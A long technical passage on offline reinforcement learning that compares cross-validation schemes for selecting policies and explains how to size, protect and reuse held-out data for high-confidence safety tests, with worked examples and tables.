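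Step 1 is repeated random subsampling into halves, so a trajectory may appear in several validation sets or in none. K-fold cross-validation uses the same formula, with fold k as S_k and the other folds as R_k, and each trajectory appears in exactly one validation set.

The K scores for a procedure come from K different policies, so their average measures the procedure rather than any single policy. Suppose procedure A scores 0.58, 0.55 and 0.57 on three splits and procedure B scores 0.66, 0.41 and 0.52. The averages are 0.567 and 0.530, so the pipeline chooses A, although B has the highest single score. A user who made only the first split would have chosen B. The pipeline then discards all six policies, retrains A, and deploys the resulting policy without scoring it.

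Holding data out is necessary because a learning procedure's own estimate of how well its policy will perform can be badly wrong. Nie and colleagues trained 36 policies on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. For each dataset, they picked the policy whose own learning algorithm estimated the highest long-term value. On the dataset that mixed medium and expert behaviour, the chosen policy had a true return of 328, while the best policy had 3,658.

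### One split and rare rewards

Nie and colleagues prove that in some problems, using a single split has a probability well above zero of picking a poor procedure that loses the user most of the achievable return. In the same problems, averaging over many splits picks the best procedure with probability approaching 1. Their proof constructs an example where good outcomes are rare.

A program moves along a chain of six states, starting at the bottom. One action moves it up a state, and the other moves it down or, at the bottom, leaves it there. The reward per step is 1/6 in the bottom state, 201 in the top state and zero in the others. The best policy always moves up, while staying at the bottom for all six steps gives a total reward of 1. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains 200 episodes. The proof gives the best sequence of actions a probability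 of 1/64, so it assumes that three episodes reach the top. Only five upward moves are needed, so the probability is actually 1/32. Adding a seventh state would make the published figure correct, and the argument works with either probability.

The user compares six procedures. Each one fits a model of the environment to its training episodes, then plans one to six steps ahead in that model. Only the six-step procedure plans far enough ahead to find that climbing is worthwhile. The other five stay at the bottom no matter how much data they have.

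The six-step procedure needs at least one of the three successful episodes in its training half, or it will never learn about the top state. It also needs at least one in the validation half, or importance sampling will give its policy a low score. The split fails if all three land in the same half, which has probability

2 × (100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) = 0.246.

On a split that works, one successful validation episode adds 64 × 201/100, or about 129, to the estimated performance of the climbing policy. The estimate for staying at the bottom is around 1. One good split in five is therefore enough to give the six-step procedure the higher average. Five random half splits fail to select it only if all five are bad, which has probability 0.246⁵, or about 1 in 1,100.

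The same counting gives the failure rate for other ways of dividing the 200 episodes, if a tie counts as a miss.

| Scheme | Policies trained per procedure | Episodes held out each time | Chance of missing the best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 1 | 40 | 52% |
| One random half | 1 | 100 | 25% |
| 2-fold | 2 | 100 | 25% |
| Two random halves | 2 | 100 | 6% |
| 5-fold | 5 | 40 | 3.8% |
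| Five random 80/20 splits | 5 | 40 | 3.7% |
| Five random halves | 5 | 100 | 0.09% |

Two-fold cross-validation is no better than one split here because both rounds use the same division of the data, so both fail if all three successes are in one half. Two independent divisions rarely both fail. Five folds and five random 80/20 splits do almost equally well, so overlap between the validation sets makes little difference. Five random halves do better because a set of 100 episodes is much more likely than a set of 40 to contain a success.

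### Folds and random halves in simulation

Nie and colleagues compared these schemes on simulated problems, where they could run each chosen policy and measure its true return. In their sepsis simulator, a policy treats patients with any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 if the patient leaves hospital and −1 if the patient dies, though the published returns appear to be multiplied by 100. In the harder version, Sepsis-POMDP, the policy's inputs omit the patient's glucose level and diabetes status.

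The other problems are TutorBot (a simulated maths tutor for children), two robot-arm tasks with 200 human demonstrations each, and Hopper. The table gives the true return after retraining on the full dataset. Its last column is for the best procedure among those compared, which doesn't necessarily produce the best possible policy.

| Problem | Procedures | 2-fold | 5-fold | Two random halves | Five random halves | Best procedure |
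|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-POMDP, 1,000 patients | 540 | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Sepsis-MDP, 200 patients | 383 | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| TutorBot, 200 students | 81 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robomimic Can-Paired | 35 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Robomimic Transport | 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper-random | 4 | 325.37 | 325.37 | 324.92 | 325.37 | 325.37 |
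| Hopper-medium | 4 | 1,227.81 | 1,304.53 | 1,296.87 | 1,304.54 | 1,392.93 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 4 | 2,530.04 | 2,530.04 | 3,481.34 | 3,657.80 | 3,657.80 |

Five random halves did at least as well as five folds on every problem, but their advantage varied widely. On Sepsis-POMDP, the random halves came close to the best of 540 procedures, while the folds led to a policy with a negative return. On Hopper-medium, the two results differ by 0.01, and with only four procedures to choose from, both schemes almost certainly picked the same one.

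The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because Nie and colleagues describe only one set of five folds and one set of five random halves for each dataset and give no error bars for these returns. Different folds might have led to a different choice on Sepsis-POMDP.

They studied the effect of repetition more thoroughly by simulating 500 selections on that problem. Selections based on a single split were spread almost evenly across the policies, including many poor ones, while those based on five splits favored the good policies much more often. The benefit of extra splits shrank as the dataset grew from 200 to 1,000 and then 5,000 patients, but did not disappear.

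### Repetitions and validation size

Five random half-splits use more repetitions than two-fold cross-validation and larger validation sets than five-fold cross-validation. Comparing the table's columns can therefore partly separate the effect of repetition from that of validation set size.

Increasing the number of random half-splits from two to five, with nothing else changed, improved the result on all eight problems. Two random half-splits and two folds give the same number of scores and the same validation size, and each scheme beat the other on four problems. With only two repetitions, these results therefore don't show the advantage that independent divisions had in the chain example.

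To see the effect of validation set size, we can compare five folds with five random halves. Both give five scores, but each fold contains 20% of the data and each random half contains 50%. The random halves did better on six problems, tied on one and were practically level on Hopper-medium, even though they left only 50% of the data for training instead of 80%.

Comparing two folds with five also suggests that fold size matters mainly for weighted importance sampling. Nie and colleagues used this estimator to score policies on the sepsis and TutorBot problems, and two large folds beat five small ones every time. On the robot problems they used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model of long-term value on the validation data. Five folds did as well as two on four of those problems and better on the fifth.

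Nie and colleagues also define K×2-fold cross-validation, which would separate the effects better. It randomly splits the data in half K times and, for each split, trains on each half and validates on the other. Every trajectory is therefore held out exactly K times, in validation sets containing half the data. They planned to evaluate this scheme, but their tables of true returns do not include it. Swapping the halves would not help in the chain example, because a split that puts all the successes in one half fails whichever half is used for training.

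The two main schemes take about the same amount of compute. With 540 procedures, both need 2,700 training runs before the final one. For each procedure, five random half splits use a total of 2.5 times the dataset for training and the same amount for evaluation, while five folds use four times the dataset for training and the whole dataset once for evaluation.

### Why leave-one-out fails

If K equals the number of trajectories, each fold contains only one, and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. It uses nearly all the data for training in every round, but it cannot compare policies with weighted importance sampling. For a single trajectory with return R and importance weight w, the estimate is

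wR / w = R.

The weight cancels, so the estimate equals the recorded return for any policy, unless w = 0, in which case the estimate is undefined. Averaging over all the folds then gives every procedure the same score, the average return of the behaviour policy.

Slightly larger folds have a milder form of the same problem. In the website example with two visits per customer, the behaviour policy gets a click on 50% of visits, and a policy that shows A with probability 0.8 gets a click on 80%. The next table gives the expected weighted estimate for that policy and for a worse policy that shows A with probability 0.2.

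| Trajectories in the fold | Better policy | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Very many | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Small folds bias both estimates towards the behaviour policy's performance and shrink the gap between them. Averaging over more folds of the same size doesn't help, because the bias is in the same direction in every fold. The 2015 search can have the same bias, since it estimates performance with weighted importance sampling and its folds may contain only two or four trajectories.

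Longer trajectories make the problem worse, because one trajectory's weight can be much larger than all the others combined. The estimate is then close to that trajectory's return, even in a fold of 200. Ordinary importance sampling avoids this bias, but its scores vary more.

### Choosing the estimator

The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of splits. Nie and colleagues repeated the Sepsis-POMDP selection with each of eleven estimators, using five random halves. Weighted importance sampling selected a policy with a return of 6.75, and two other forms of importance sampling selected policies with returns of 4.47 and 4.68. Eight versions of fitted Q-evaluation, with different network sizes and training settings, led to returns between 2.84 and −75.54. Fitted Q-evaluation assumes that the observed state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is false in Sepsis-POMDP.

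Cross-validation can also help choose the estimator. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024) compare estimators for a single fixed policy in one-step decisions. They split the data at random into two parts, then apply each candidate estimator to the first part and an unbiased estimator, such as importance sampling, to the second. The unbiased estimate is a noisy substitute for the policy's true performance, and the loss is the squared difference between the two estimates. They repeat this over ten random splits and choose the estimator with the lowest sum of the mean and standard deviation of its losses.

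This works even though the substitute is noisy. The two parts contain different data, so the expected loss is

bias² + variance of the estimator + variance of the substitute.

The last term does not depend on the estimator being evaluated, so if the split sizes are the same for all estimators, it adds the same amount to each and does not change their ranking. However, the substitute must be unbiased. If it is biased, the first term becomes the squared difference between the two biases, and an estimator with a similar bias will look good. Cief and colleagues observed this effect in their experiments.

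Their method uses random splits because K folds would tie the size of each validation set to the number of repetitions. It divides the data between the two estimators in proportion to their variances, so the noisier one gets more data. Let σ² be the variance of one observation under the estimator, and τ² the variance under the substitute. With n observations in total, the expected loss is bias² + 2(σ² + τ²)/n. The estimator's expected squared error on all the data is bias² + σ²/n, so the loss includes its variance twice. Suppose one estimator is unbiased with a standard error of 0.030, and another has a bias of 0.035 and almost no variance. The first is slightly better, at 0.0009 against 0.0012, but doubling its variance raises its figure to 0.0018, so the method chooses the second. The error is small in this case because the two estimators are almost equally good.

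Cief and colleagues tested cross-validation on nine public datasets with between 214 and 20,000 examples. When choosing among three standard estimators, it was more accurate on average than two earlier selection methods. They also used it to tune seven other estimators under 90 conditions. Settings derived from theory, where available, generally did best, and cross-validation often matched them.

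Cief and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning open, and long trajectories are a serious obstacle. In the website example with 20 visits and α = 0.5, one importance-weighted return has a standard deviation of 8.4. If the estimator being tested had a standard deviation of 0.3, the rule would assign it about one trajectory in 800 and leave the rest for the substitute. The pipeline also needs an estimator that works for every policy it compares, whereas Cief and colleagues choose one for a single policy. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) uses tournaments to choose an estimator instead.

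### What retraining adds

After selecting the best procedure, Nie and colleagues retrained with it on the full dataset instead of deploying one of the policies already trained on half the data. They plotted the true return of each procedure's policy after training on 50% and on 100% of the data. Most policies improved with the full dataset, and the gain was largest for small datasets and for the harder robot tasks.

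Retraining relies on the assumption that the best procedure with half the data will also be the best with all of it. This can fail because the best model size often grows with the dataset. For the 5,000-patient version of Sepsis-POMDP, Nie and colleagues found that the networks they had used for 200 and 1,000 patients were too small, and they added larger ones. Five-fold cross-validation has an advantage here because it trains each procedure on 80% of the data, but its smaller validation sets give noisier scores.

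Retraining also leaves no data for scoring the final policy. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline gives no accurate estimate of that policy's performance. The winner's average score is a poor substitute because it comes from policies trained on less data and is probably too high. If 540 procedures were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the highest average would be about three standard errors above the true value.

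### Keeping the best policy from many splits

In the well-known study *The artificial intelligence clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues derived a treatment policy from real patients' hospital records. Nie and colleagues report that the intensive-care dataset covered about 14,000 patients. They group the study with methods that choose a policy by off-policy evaluation on a single split of the data, without accounting for how the randomness of that split affects training or evaluation.

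More splits do not solve the problem if the user keeps the highest-scoring policy from any of them, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose one procedure runs on 100 random splits with 200 validation trajectories each, and every resulting policy has a true performance of 0.45. The highest score would be about 0.503 by the calculation used earlier for an overfitted candidate, which is above the floor of 0.50, while the average score would stay close to 0.45. In practice the validation sets overlap, so the errors are correlated and the highest score is less inflated, but still too high on average.

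Averaging each procedure's scores across folds makes the choice depend less on one lucky split. If a user instead keeps the single policy with the best validation score, that policy's validation set can no longer provide an unbiased test, because it was used to select the policy.

### Other ways to compare procedures

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, scores procedures without held-out trajectories. Each setting's score is the average value that its own learning algorithm predicts at the end of training, which is close to the approach that failed on Hopper. The study also checked each policy in 100 simulated episodes, which a user with only recorded data cannot do.

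*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) chooses settings for a program that will go on to learn in the real environment. It fits a model of the environment to recorded transitions, and the model makes predictions by looking up the most similar ones. Each procedure learns inside this model and is scored by its return there. This avoids importance weights, but the scores depend on how accurate the model is.

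If some real interaction is acceptable, the user can test candidate policies directly. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained offline under different settings and uses a fixed amount of interaction to choose among them and improve them. In safe offline reinforcement learning, a policy has to pass the safety test before anyone runs it, so this option can't help choose the first policy to deploy.

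### Adding a safety guarantee

Split-Select-Retrain has no safety guarantee. It sets no minimum performance and cannot output No Solution Found, so it returns a policy even if every procedure is bad. In the table above, its choice on Sepsis-MDP had a return of −7.85, and even the best of the 383 procedures had −1.94.

An outer safety set restores the guarantee:

1. Divide the dataset once into training data D₁ and safety data D₂.
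2. Run the whole pipeline on D₁, including the random halves, the choice of estimator and the selection of A*.
3. Retrain A* on all of D₁ to get the candidate π_c.
4. Run the safety test once on π_c with D₂.

The candidate depends only on D₁ and some random numbers, so the proof for folds inside the training data applies unchanged. It holds for any number of procedures, however poor the estimator used to compare them. Fitted Q-evaluation may lead the pipeline to choose a terrible candidate, but that candidate still has to pass a test that doesn't use fitted Q-evaluation.

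The guarantee is lost if the safety data D₂ influences any earlier step. For example, a user might choose between two estimators by checking which agrees better with D₂. Or, after a failed test, the user might draw new random halves and test the new winner on the same D₂, which gives a bad policy a second chance to pass.

This leaves less data for selection and retraining. If a hospital has records for 1,000 patients and follows the one-fifth rule of Thomas and colleagues, the pipeline gets 200 patients and each random half contains 100. Nie and colleagues found that most policies in Sepsis-POMDP performed poorly with 200 patients, though repeated splits also helped most at that size.

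The pipeline's score also needs to change, because an average of estimated performance doesn't reflect whether the candidate can pass the safety test. In the website example with 20 visits, the pipeline could choose the policy that always shows A, which would waste the test because 320 safety trajectories are too few to certify that policy. The user could instead average the score f from the 2015 search, which switches to the predicted lower bound when a policy looks likely to fail. Nie and colleagues didn't test this score, but they did try choosing by a bootstrap lower bound on a single split. That selected poor policies, and they suggest that the bound was too conservative. The score f is less conservative because it doesn't depend on the size of the bound once a policy seems likely to pass.

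A policy that passes the safety test is ready to deploy as it stands. Running A* again on D₁ and D₂ together would produce a different policy, which the test does not cover.

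## Choosing the size of the safety data and keeping it untouched

Cross-validation within the training data preserves the safety guarantee only if an outer split sets the safety data aside first. The user has to decide how many trajectories to hold back and keep them from influencing the candidate policy before the safety test.

### How many trajectories to hold back

More training data usually leads to a better candidate, while more safety data narrows the margin by which the candidate must beat the floor. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of safety trajectories, so the first few hundred reduce it most. With 1,000 trajectories in total and Hoeffding's bound at δ = 0.05, raising the safety data from 200 trajectories to 500 cuts the margin by 0.032, but raising it from 500 to 800 cuts it by only another 0.011.

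The best split therefore depends on how quickly the candidate improves with more training data. The next table compares two invented learning procedures. With n training trajectories, the fast learner finds a candidate with performance 0.60 − 0.5/√n, and the slow learner finds one with performance 0.60 − 1/√n. The floor is 0.50, and single-trajectory estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3. The chances of passing come from a normal approximation.

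| Safety data | Training data | Margin | Fast learner's candidate | Chance of passing | Slow learner's candidate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0.087 | 0.582 | 42% | 0.565 | 15% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.055 | 0.578 | 96% | 0.555 | 52% |
| 600 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.575 | 98% | 0.550 | 50% |
| 800 | 200 | 0.043 | 0.565 | 98% | 0.529 | 9% |

Holding back 80% works well for the fast learner but is the worst choice for the slow one. Holding back 50% or 60% is reasonable for both. The fast learner passes equally often with 600 and 800 safety trajectories, but returns a slightly better policy with 600. In practice, nobody knows these curves beforehand, and a candidate with erratic importance weights needs more safety data than this table suggests.

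### Splits in use

Published splits vary widely, and few come with reasons. Thomas and colleagues hold back 80% of the data without explaining why. UMass' tutorial page *Safety Test* holds back 60%, calls this choice arbitrary and describes the best partition as an open question. Hoag and colleagues write that the size of the safety data is meant to allow bounds such as Hoeffding's, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of trajectories, so this reason doesn't determine how much data to hold back.

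Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, hold back 93% of their data for testing, because tight bounds need more data. They collect 300 mountain car trajectories at a time from an existing controller, learn from 20 and test on the other 280. Two of their three learning methods found policies better than the controller. A bootstrap bound based on weighted importance sampling never showed this improvement, but bounds that used a fitted model of the environment did. Estimates from a fitted model can be biased, however, so a lower bound computed from them may be too high.

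At the other extreme, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back about 5% of their data for the safety test. They train a language model to give helpful responses while keeping average harmfulness, as scored by a separate cost model trained on human judgements, below a limit. In one experiment they use 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test.

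Although 5% is a small share of the data, the margin depends on the number of safety samples, and here there are 4,000. At δ = 0.1, a t-test on that many samples has a margin of 0.020 standard deviations. Holding back 80% of the data would reduce the margin to 0.005, which would hardly matter unless the candidate were very close to the limit. The test also avoids importance weights, because the tested model can write new responses to the safety prompts and the cost model can score them. In most offline reinforcement learning, nobody can run the candidate before it passes the test, so 5% would usually be too little.

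During training, Chittepu and colleagues enforce a stricter limit than in the safety test. They add four times the t-test margin for the current batch and twice the margin for the safety data. This is a stronger version of the doubled margin in the UMass tutorial. The guarantee doesn't depend on these larger margins.

They checked the error rate in 30 trials, each with 1,000 resampled training examples. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe. If the true error rate were 10%, the maximum they allow, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, but these trials were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. In the experiment with 4,000 safety samples, they ran the method once at each of five limits and got a safe model every time. An earlier method without a safety test produced unsafe models at the two strictest limits.

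These results and the guarantee apply to the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. The published algorithm compares the average cost with zero, which is correct only when the limit is zero. For any other limit, the test has to subtract the limit from the average cost first.

### Searching for the best fraction

A user can fix the fraction in advance, as in *SNPL* (2025), which adapts the 2015 method to several outcomes and uses it as a baseline. A user can also estimate from data which fraction would work best. The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for algorithms with safety guarantees, offers such a search. The *Coming soon* page on the Seldonian ML website listed an automated choice of split among the features planned for spring 2023.

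The documentation page Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* lists the functions involved. For each fraction under consideration, the search works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a mock training set and a mock safety set, with replacement, from the real training data. Their sizes follow from the fraction.
2. Run the whole algorithm on the mock sets and record whether the candidate passes.
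3. Repeat this many times. The share of passes estimates the probability of passing at this fraction.

Helper functions in the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.utils.hyperparam_utils* put a confidence bound on that probability. For example, if 70 of 100 trials pass, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 0.60 to 0.79. The search then returns a fraction and a new split of the dataset.

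The estimate can be too optimistic, because the same trajectory can appear in both mock sets. If the mock training set has as many draws as there are trajectories available, it will contain about 63% of them. A candidate that overfits those trajectories will do well on much of the mock safety set too. The Seldonian Toolkit has a setting for "sampling pools", which would prevent this overlap if the pools are disjoint, but the documentation does not define the term.

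The search also selects only for a high probability of passing, so it may choose a split that reliably produces tiny improvements. The documented resampling function is for supervised learning, so users with trajectory data would have to resample whole trajectories.

The guarantee depends on whether a trajectory that the search has examined can later enter the safety data. The documentation does not cover this, but the functions it lists would allow it. One function joins the training and safety data back together, with the training data first. Another splits a dataset by a new fraction, by default without shuffling.

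If the new training data is taken from the start of the joined dataset, a search that begins with 400 of 1,000 trajectories for training and ends with 600 leaves 400 unexamined trajectories for the safety test. If it ends with 200 instead, the search has already examined 200 of the 800 trajectories in the safety data. Shuffling before the new split would mix examined trajectories into the safety data in either case.

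A search that only moves trajectories out of the safety data keeps the guarantee. If the trajectories are in random order and the search uses the first n, whether it stops at n depends only on those trajectories and some random numbers. Given these, the remaining trajectories are still independent and unused, so the proof for a single split applies to them. The proof allows the size of the safety data to depend on the training data.

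The guarantee weakens if examined trajectories can return to the safety data. With any one fraction fixed in advance, the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ. A search over r fractions can return an unacceptable policy only if at least one of the r versions of the algorithm would, which has probability at most rδ. With five fractions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.25. Running the safety test at level δ/r brings the bound back to δ. If the search also tunes other settings on the examined data, r must be the total number of combinations of fraction and settings.

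### Hidden links between training and safety data

Even with a fixed fraction, the safety data can influence the candidate in ways that are easy to miss.

Related trajectories often end up in both the training data and the safety data. For example, a hospital may record several admissions for the same patient, and a random split by admission will put some in each set. A policy that fits these patients' quirks then does better in the safety test than on new patients. Dividing a single trajectory's transitions between the two sets causes the same problem. It also prevents importance sampling from computing the trajectory's weight, which depends on all of its actions.

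Related trajectories within the safety data also make the margin too narrow. If the data has 800 trajectories, four from each of 200 patients, and estimates from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, their average varies as much as an average over 320 independent trajectories. A t-test that assumes all 800 are independent will pass a policy exactly at the floor about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

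The solution is to keep all of a patient's trajectories on one side of the split and reduce them to a single average before computing the bound. IAML, an online machine learning course, calls the corresponding cross-validation method grouped K-fold. Dividing a patient's trajectories between folds of the training data only distorts the comparison of procedures, but dividing them between the training and safety data invalidates the guarantee.

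Importance weights can also make the candidate policy depend on the safety data. If nobody recorded the behaviour policy's action probabilities, the user has to estimate them. If the user estimates them from the whole dataset, the safety data affects the weights used in the candidate search.

Radi and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy from the test data alone, which can cancel out some chance variation. Suppose ten customers visit the shopping website once each and seven happen to see advertisement A, although the true probability is 0.5. For the policy that always shows A, using the true probability gives an estimate of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, while using the observed frequency gives the correct value, 0.7/0.7 = 1. But the importance-weighted returns all depend on the same estimated behaviour policy, so they are no longer independent and the exact bound doesn't apply.

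Estimating the behaviour policy from the training data avoids both problems, but small errors compound over a customer's visits. With 200 training customers who each visit 20 times, the estimated probability of A has a standard error of about 0.008, so an estimate of 0.49 would not be surprising. The estimated performance of the policy that always shows A would then be too high by a factor of (0.50/0.49)²⁰, or about 1.5. The best remedy is to record the true probabilities when collecting the data. Without them, the guarantee is only approximate, however carefully the user splits the data.

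Preprocessing can also leak information from the safety data into the candidate policy. A user might scale the states, fill in missing measurements or group similar patients before splitting the data. These steps become part of the policy because they determine its inputs. If the user fits them to all the data, the candidate is no longer fixed given the training data. The user should fit every such step to the training data, freeze it, and apply it to the safety data. A learned cost model like that of Chittepu and colleagues should be treated the same way. Limits for rescaling returns should come from knowledge of the problem, since the highest return in the data may not be the highest possible.

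*Available Guardrails* (2026) follows the same practice in a different setting, where a model answers only if it is confident enough. The system builds several candidate rules on one half of its planning data and compares them on the other half. It keeps the best rule and refits the score behind it on all the planning data. This refit is safe because it happens before the system uses the separate certification data.

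The performance floor, J_min, is a partial exception to the rule against using the safety data. The proof for a single split still works if the user computes J_min from the safety data, because it requires only that L rarely exceeds the candidate policy's true performance. But the guarantee is then relative to this estimate, which may differ from the baseline policy's true performance. If the baseline's true performance is 0.52 and the estimate is 0.50, a policy with a true performance of 0.51 can correctly pass and still be worse than the baseline.

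### Trying again after a failed test

After a failed test, a user may be tempted to draw a new random split of the whole dataset and start again. Each run has an error probability of at most δ, but the user deploys the first policy that passes. Over ten runs at δ = 0.05, the union bound guarantees only that the overall error probability is at most 0.5.

The actual figure depends on how much the runs have in common. If the ten runs were independent and each passed an unacceptable policy 5% of the time, at least one would do so with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But two random safety sets that each contain 80% of the data share 80% of their trajectories on average. If every run proposed the same policy, just below the floor, the probability that at least one run passed it would be about 15% by a normal approximation, which is still three times the permitted 5%.

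A user who wants ten attempts can plan for them by running each test at level 0.005. With 800 safety trajectories, this raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.043 to 0.058. The user must count every attempt, including those that end in No Solution Found.

The same correction works for several candidates tested on one fixed set of safety data, as long as the user learns only whether each one passed. The user tries another candidate only if all the earlier ones failed, so the training data and random numbers determine the whole list of candidates in advance, and the union bound applies to that list. If the user also sees the lower bounds, or looks at which safety trajectories went badly, the next candidate can depend on the safety data in many more ways and the correction no longer works.

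The NeurIPS tutorial *From Tuning to Guarantees* treats this kind of selection as multiple hypothesis testing, where each setting must pass its own statistical test. Testing in an order fixed in advance can avoid dividing δ among the tests. For example, *Available Guardrails* tests a series of thresholds in a planned order and stops at the first failure.

To apply this to mixed policies, a user could fix π with the training data and test α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, each at the full level δ. The user would stop at the first failure and return the last mixture that passed. In the earlier website example with 320 safety trajectories, the typical lower bounds for these three values were 0.514, 0.522 and 0.490. With a floor of 0.50, the user would return the mixture with α = 0.2.

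This procedure is safe because it can return an unacceptable mixture only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes. That mixture is fixed before the safety test, so it passes with probability at most δ. However, the search ends at the first failure, even if a later mixture would have passed.

### Reusing safety data as new data arrive

Some users can keep collecting trajectories. For them, Thomas and colleagues propose Daedalus, from which they derived the Daedalus2 algorithm of their experiments. Daedalus keeps a list of accepted policies that starts with the initial policy. In each round, it does the following:

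1. Run the accepted policy with the highest estimated performance to collect a batch of trajectories.
2. Add one fifth of the batch to the training data and the rest to the safety data.
3. Search the training data for a candidate and test it on the safety data.
4. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance is higher than that of every accepted policy, add it to the list and empty the safety data.

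The safety data keep growing as long as candidates fail. This growth does not make them depend on the candidates, because the initial policy collects every batch and the candidates come only from the training data. The test in each round therefore errs with probability at most δ.

Emptying the safety data after each success leaves the next test with fewer trajectories and a wider margin of error. In mountain car, with batches of 50, each round adds 40 safety trajectories. After 18 rounds there could be 720, but if the algorithm has just accepted a policy, the next test will have only 40. By Hoeffding's bound, for estimates between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.194 with 40 trajectories and 0.046 with 720.

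Daedalus2 never discards its safety data, so old safety data can indirectly affect later candidates. The data help determine whether the first candidate passes, and so which policy collects the next batch. The training part of that batch shapes the second candidate, which is then tested on data that include the old safety data. Thomas and colleagues compare this to choosing a hypothesis from an experiment and then testing it on the data from the same experiment. Daedalus2 also uses the safety data to estimate which accepted policy is best, which adds a smaller link between the safety data and later candidates.

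They accept this because they expect the effect to be small. The safety data affects the search only through the choice of which policy to run, whereas a larger safety set improves every later test. They also expect the concentration inequality to be conservative enough to far outweigh the added error. With that inequality, Daedalus2 keeps its exact guarantee for each test up to the first change of policy, because the initial policy collects all the data until then.

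This judgement about size is not a proof, and the argument about caution doesn't carry over to the bootstrap, whose error rate is already close to δ. Still, the low error rates in the experiments suggest that the reuse did little harm there, even with the bootstrap. A user who needs an exact guarantee after the first change should use Daedalus or test only on trajectories collected since that change.

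Radi and colleagues use new trajectories for every test and say that this avoids the multiple comparisons problem. New trajectories remove the link between old test data and new candidates, but the chance of an error still grows with each round. Their program stops at the first policy that passes and allows up to ten rounds at δ = 0.05, so the union bound on the overall error probability is again 0.5.

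If the number of rounds has a limit, the user can divide δ by that limit. Otherwise, the user can run the test in round k at level δ/(k(k + 1)), because these levels never add up to more than δ. At δ = 0.05, the first three tests have levels of 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Later tests are stricter, but Daedalus2 and similar methods have more safety data by then, which at least partly offsets the stricter levels.

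## Rotating the safety test through the folds

All the schemes so far reserve one set of trajectories for the safety test. Another scheme uses every trajectory both to learn policies and to test one. The user runs K-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset but replaces the usual scoring with a safety test. The policy π_k, learned without fold k, must pass its test on fold k. With 1,000 trajectories and K = 5, each policy is learned from 800 trajectories and tested on the other 200.

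No published algorithm for offline reinforcement learning seems to rotate its safety test through the folds. Thomas and colleagues use folds only to search for the candidate policy, as do Theocharous and colleagues. The guarantees below therefore come from general results in statistics and learning theory, applied here to policies, and no experiments with trajectories support them.

The most similar methods in use estimate a policy's value but don't test whether it meets a required minimum. For example, *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022) describes software that learns a treatment policy on all folds but one, estimates the policy's value on the remaining fold, and averages the estimates over the folds.

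### Each test on its own

Given the other folds, π_k is fixed, and the trajectories in fold k are independent and were not used to choose it. The proof for a single split therefore applies to each fold separately, so the lower confidence bound L_k for π_k at error level δ exceeds J(π_k) with probability at most δ.

The tests are hard to combine because their results can depend on each other. The training data for π_2 includes fold 1, and the training data for π_1 includes fold 2.

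Even a single test is valid only if every choice that affects π_k uses only data from its own K − 1 training folds. If the user tunes the mixing parameter α once, by cross-validation on the whole dataset, fold k influences π_k through α, so the user has to repeat the tuning inside each round. In the earlier example with eleven values of α and 20 folds, finding one candidate took 221 searches, so finding five would take 1,105. All of a patient's trajectories also have to stay in one fold, because each fold is safety data in one round and training data in the others.

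### Returning one of the K policies

The simplest way to combine the tests is to run each one at level δ/K. The algorithm can return an unacceptable policy only if at least one of the K lower bounds is too high, and by the union bound

Pr(L_k > J(π_k) for some k) ≤ K × δ/K = δ.

The union bound holds no matter how the tests depend on one another. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K lower bounds are correct at once, so the user may return any policy that passes. The user can even choose among the passing policies using the whole dataset, for example by picking the one with the highest lower bound or the highest estimated performance on all 1,000 trajectories.

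For estimates between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin for each test is

√(ln(K/δ) / (2n/K)),

where n is the total number of trajectories. With n = 1,000, K = 5 and δ = 0.05, this is √(4.61/400), or about 0.107. A single split that also trains on 800 trajectories and tests on 200 has a margin of 0.087. For the extra 0.020, the user gets five attempts instead of one.

More folds give each policy more training data but make its test harder to pass. *AICO* (2025), which tests whether a feature matters to a supervised learning model, describes the same trade-off. With more folds, each of its tests has a smaller sample and a stricter Bonferroni correction. The table shows how quickly the margin grows with the number of folds when there are 1,000 trajectories. The last column is for the random mixture described below.

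| Folds | Training trajectories per policy | Trajectories per test | Margin at level δ/K | Margin for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 800 | 200 | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 900 | 100 | 0.163 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 950 | 50 | 0.245 | 0.173 |

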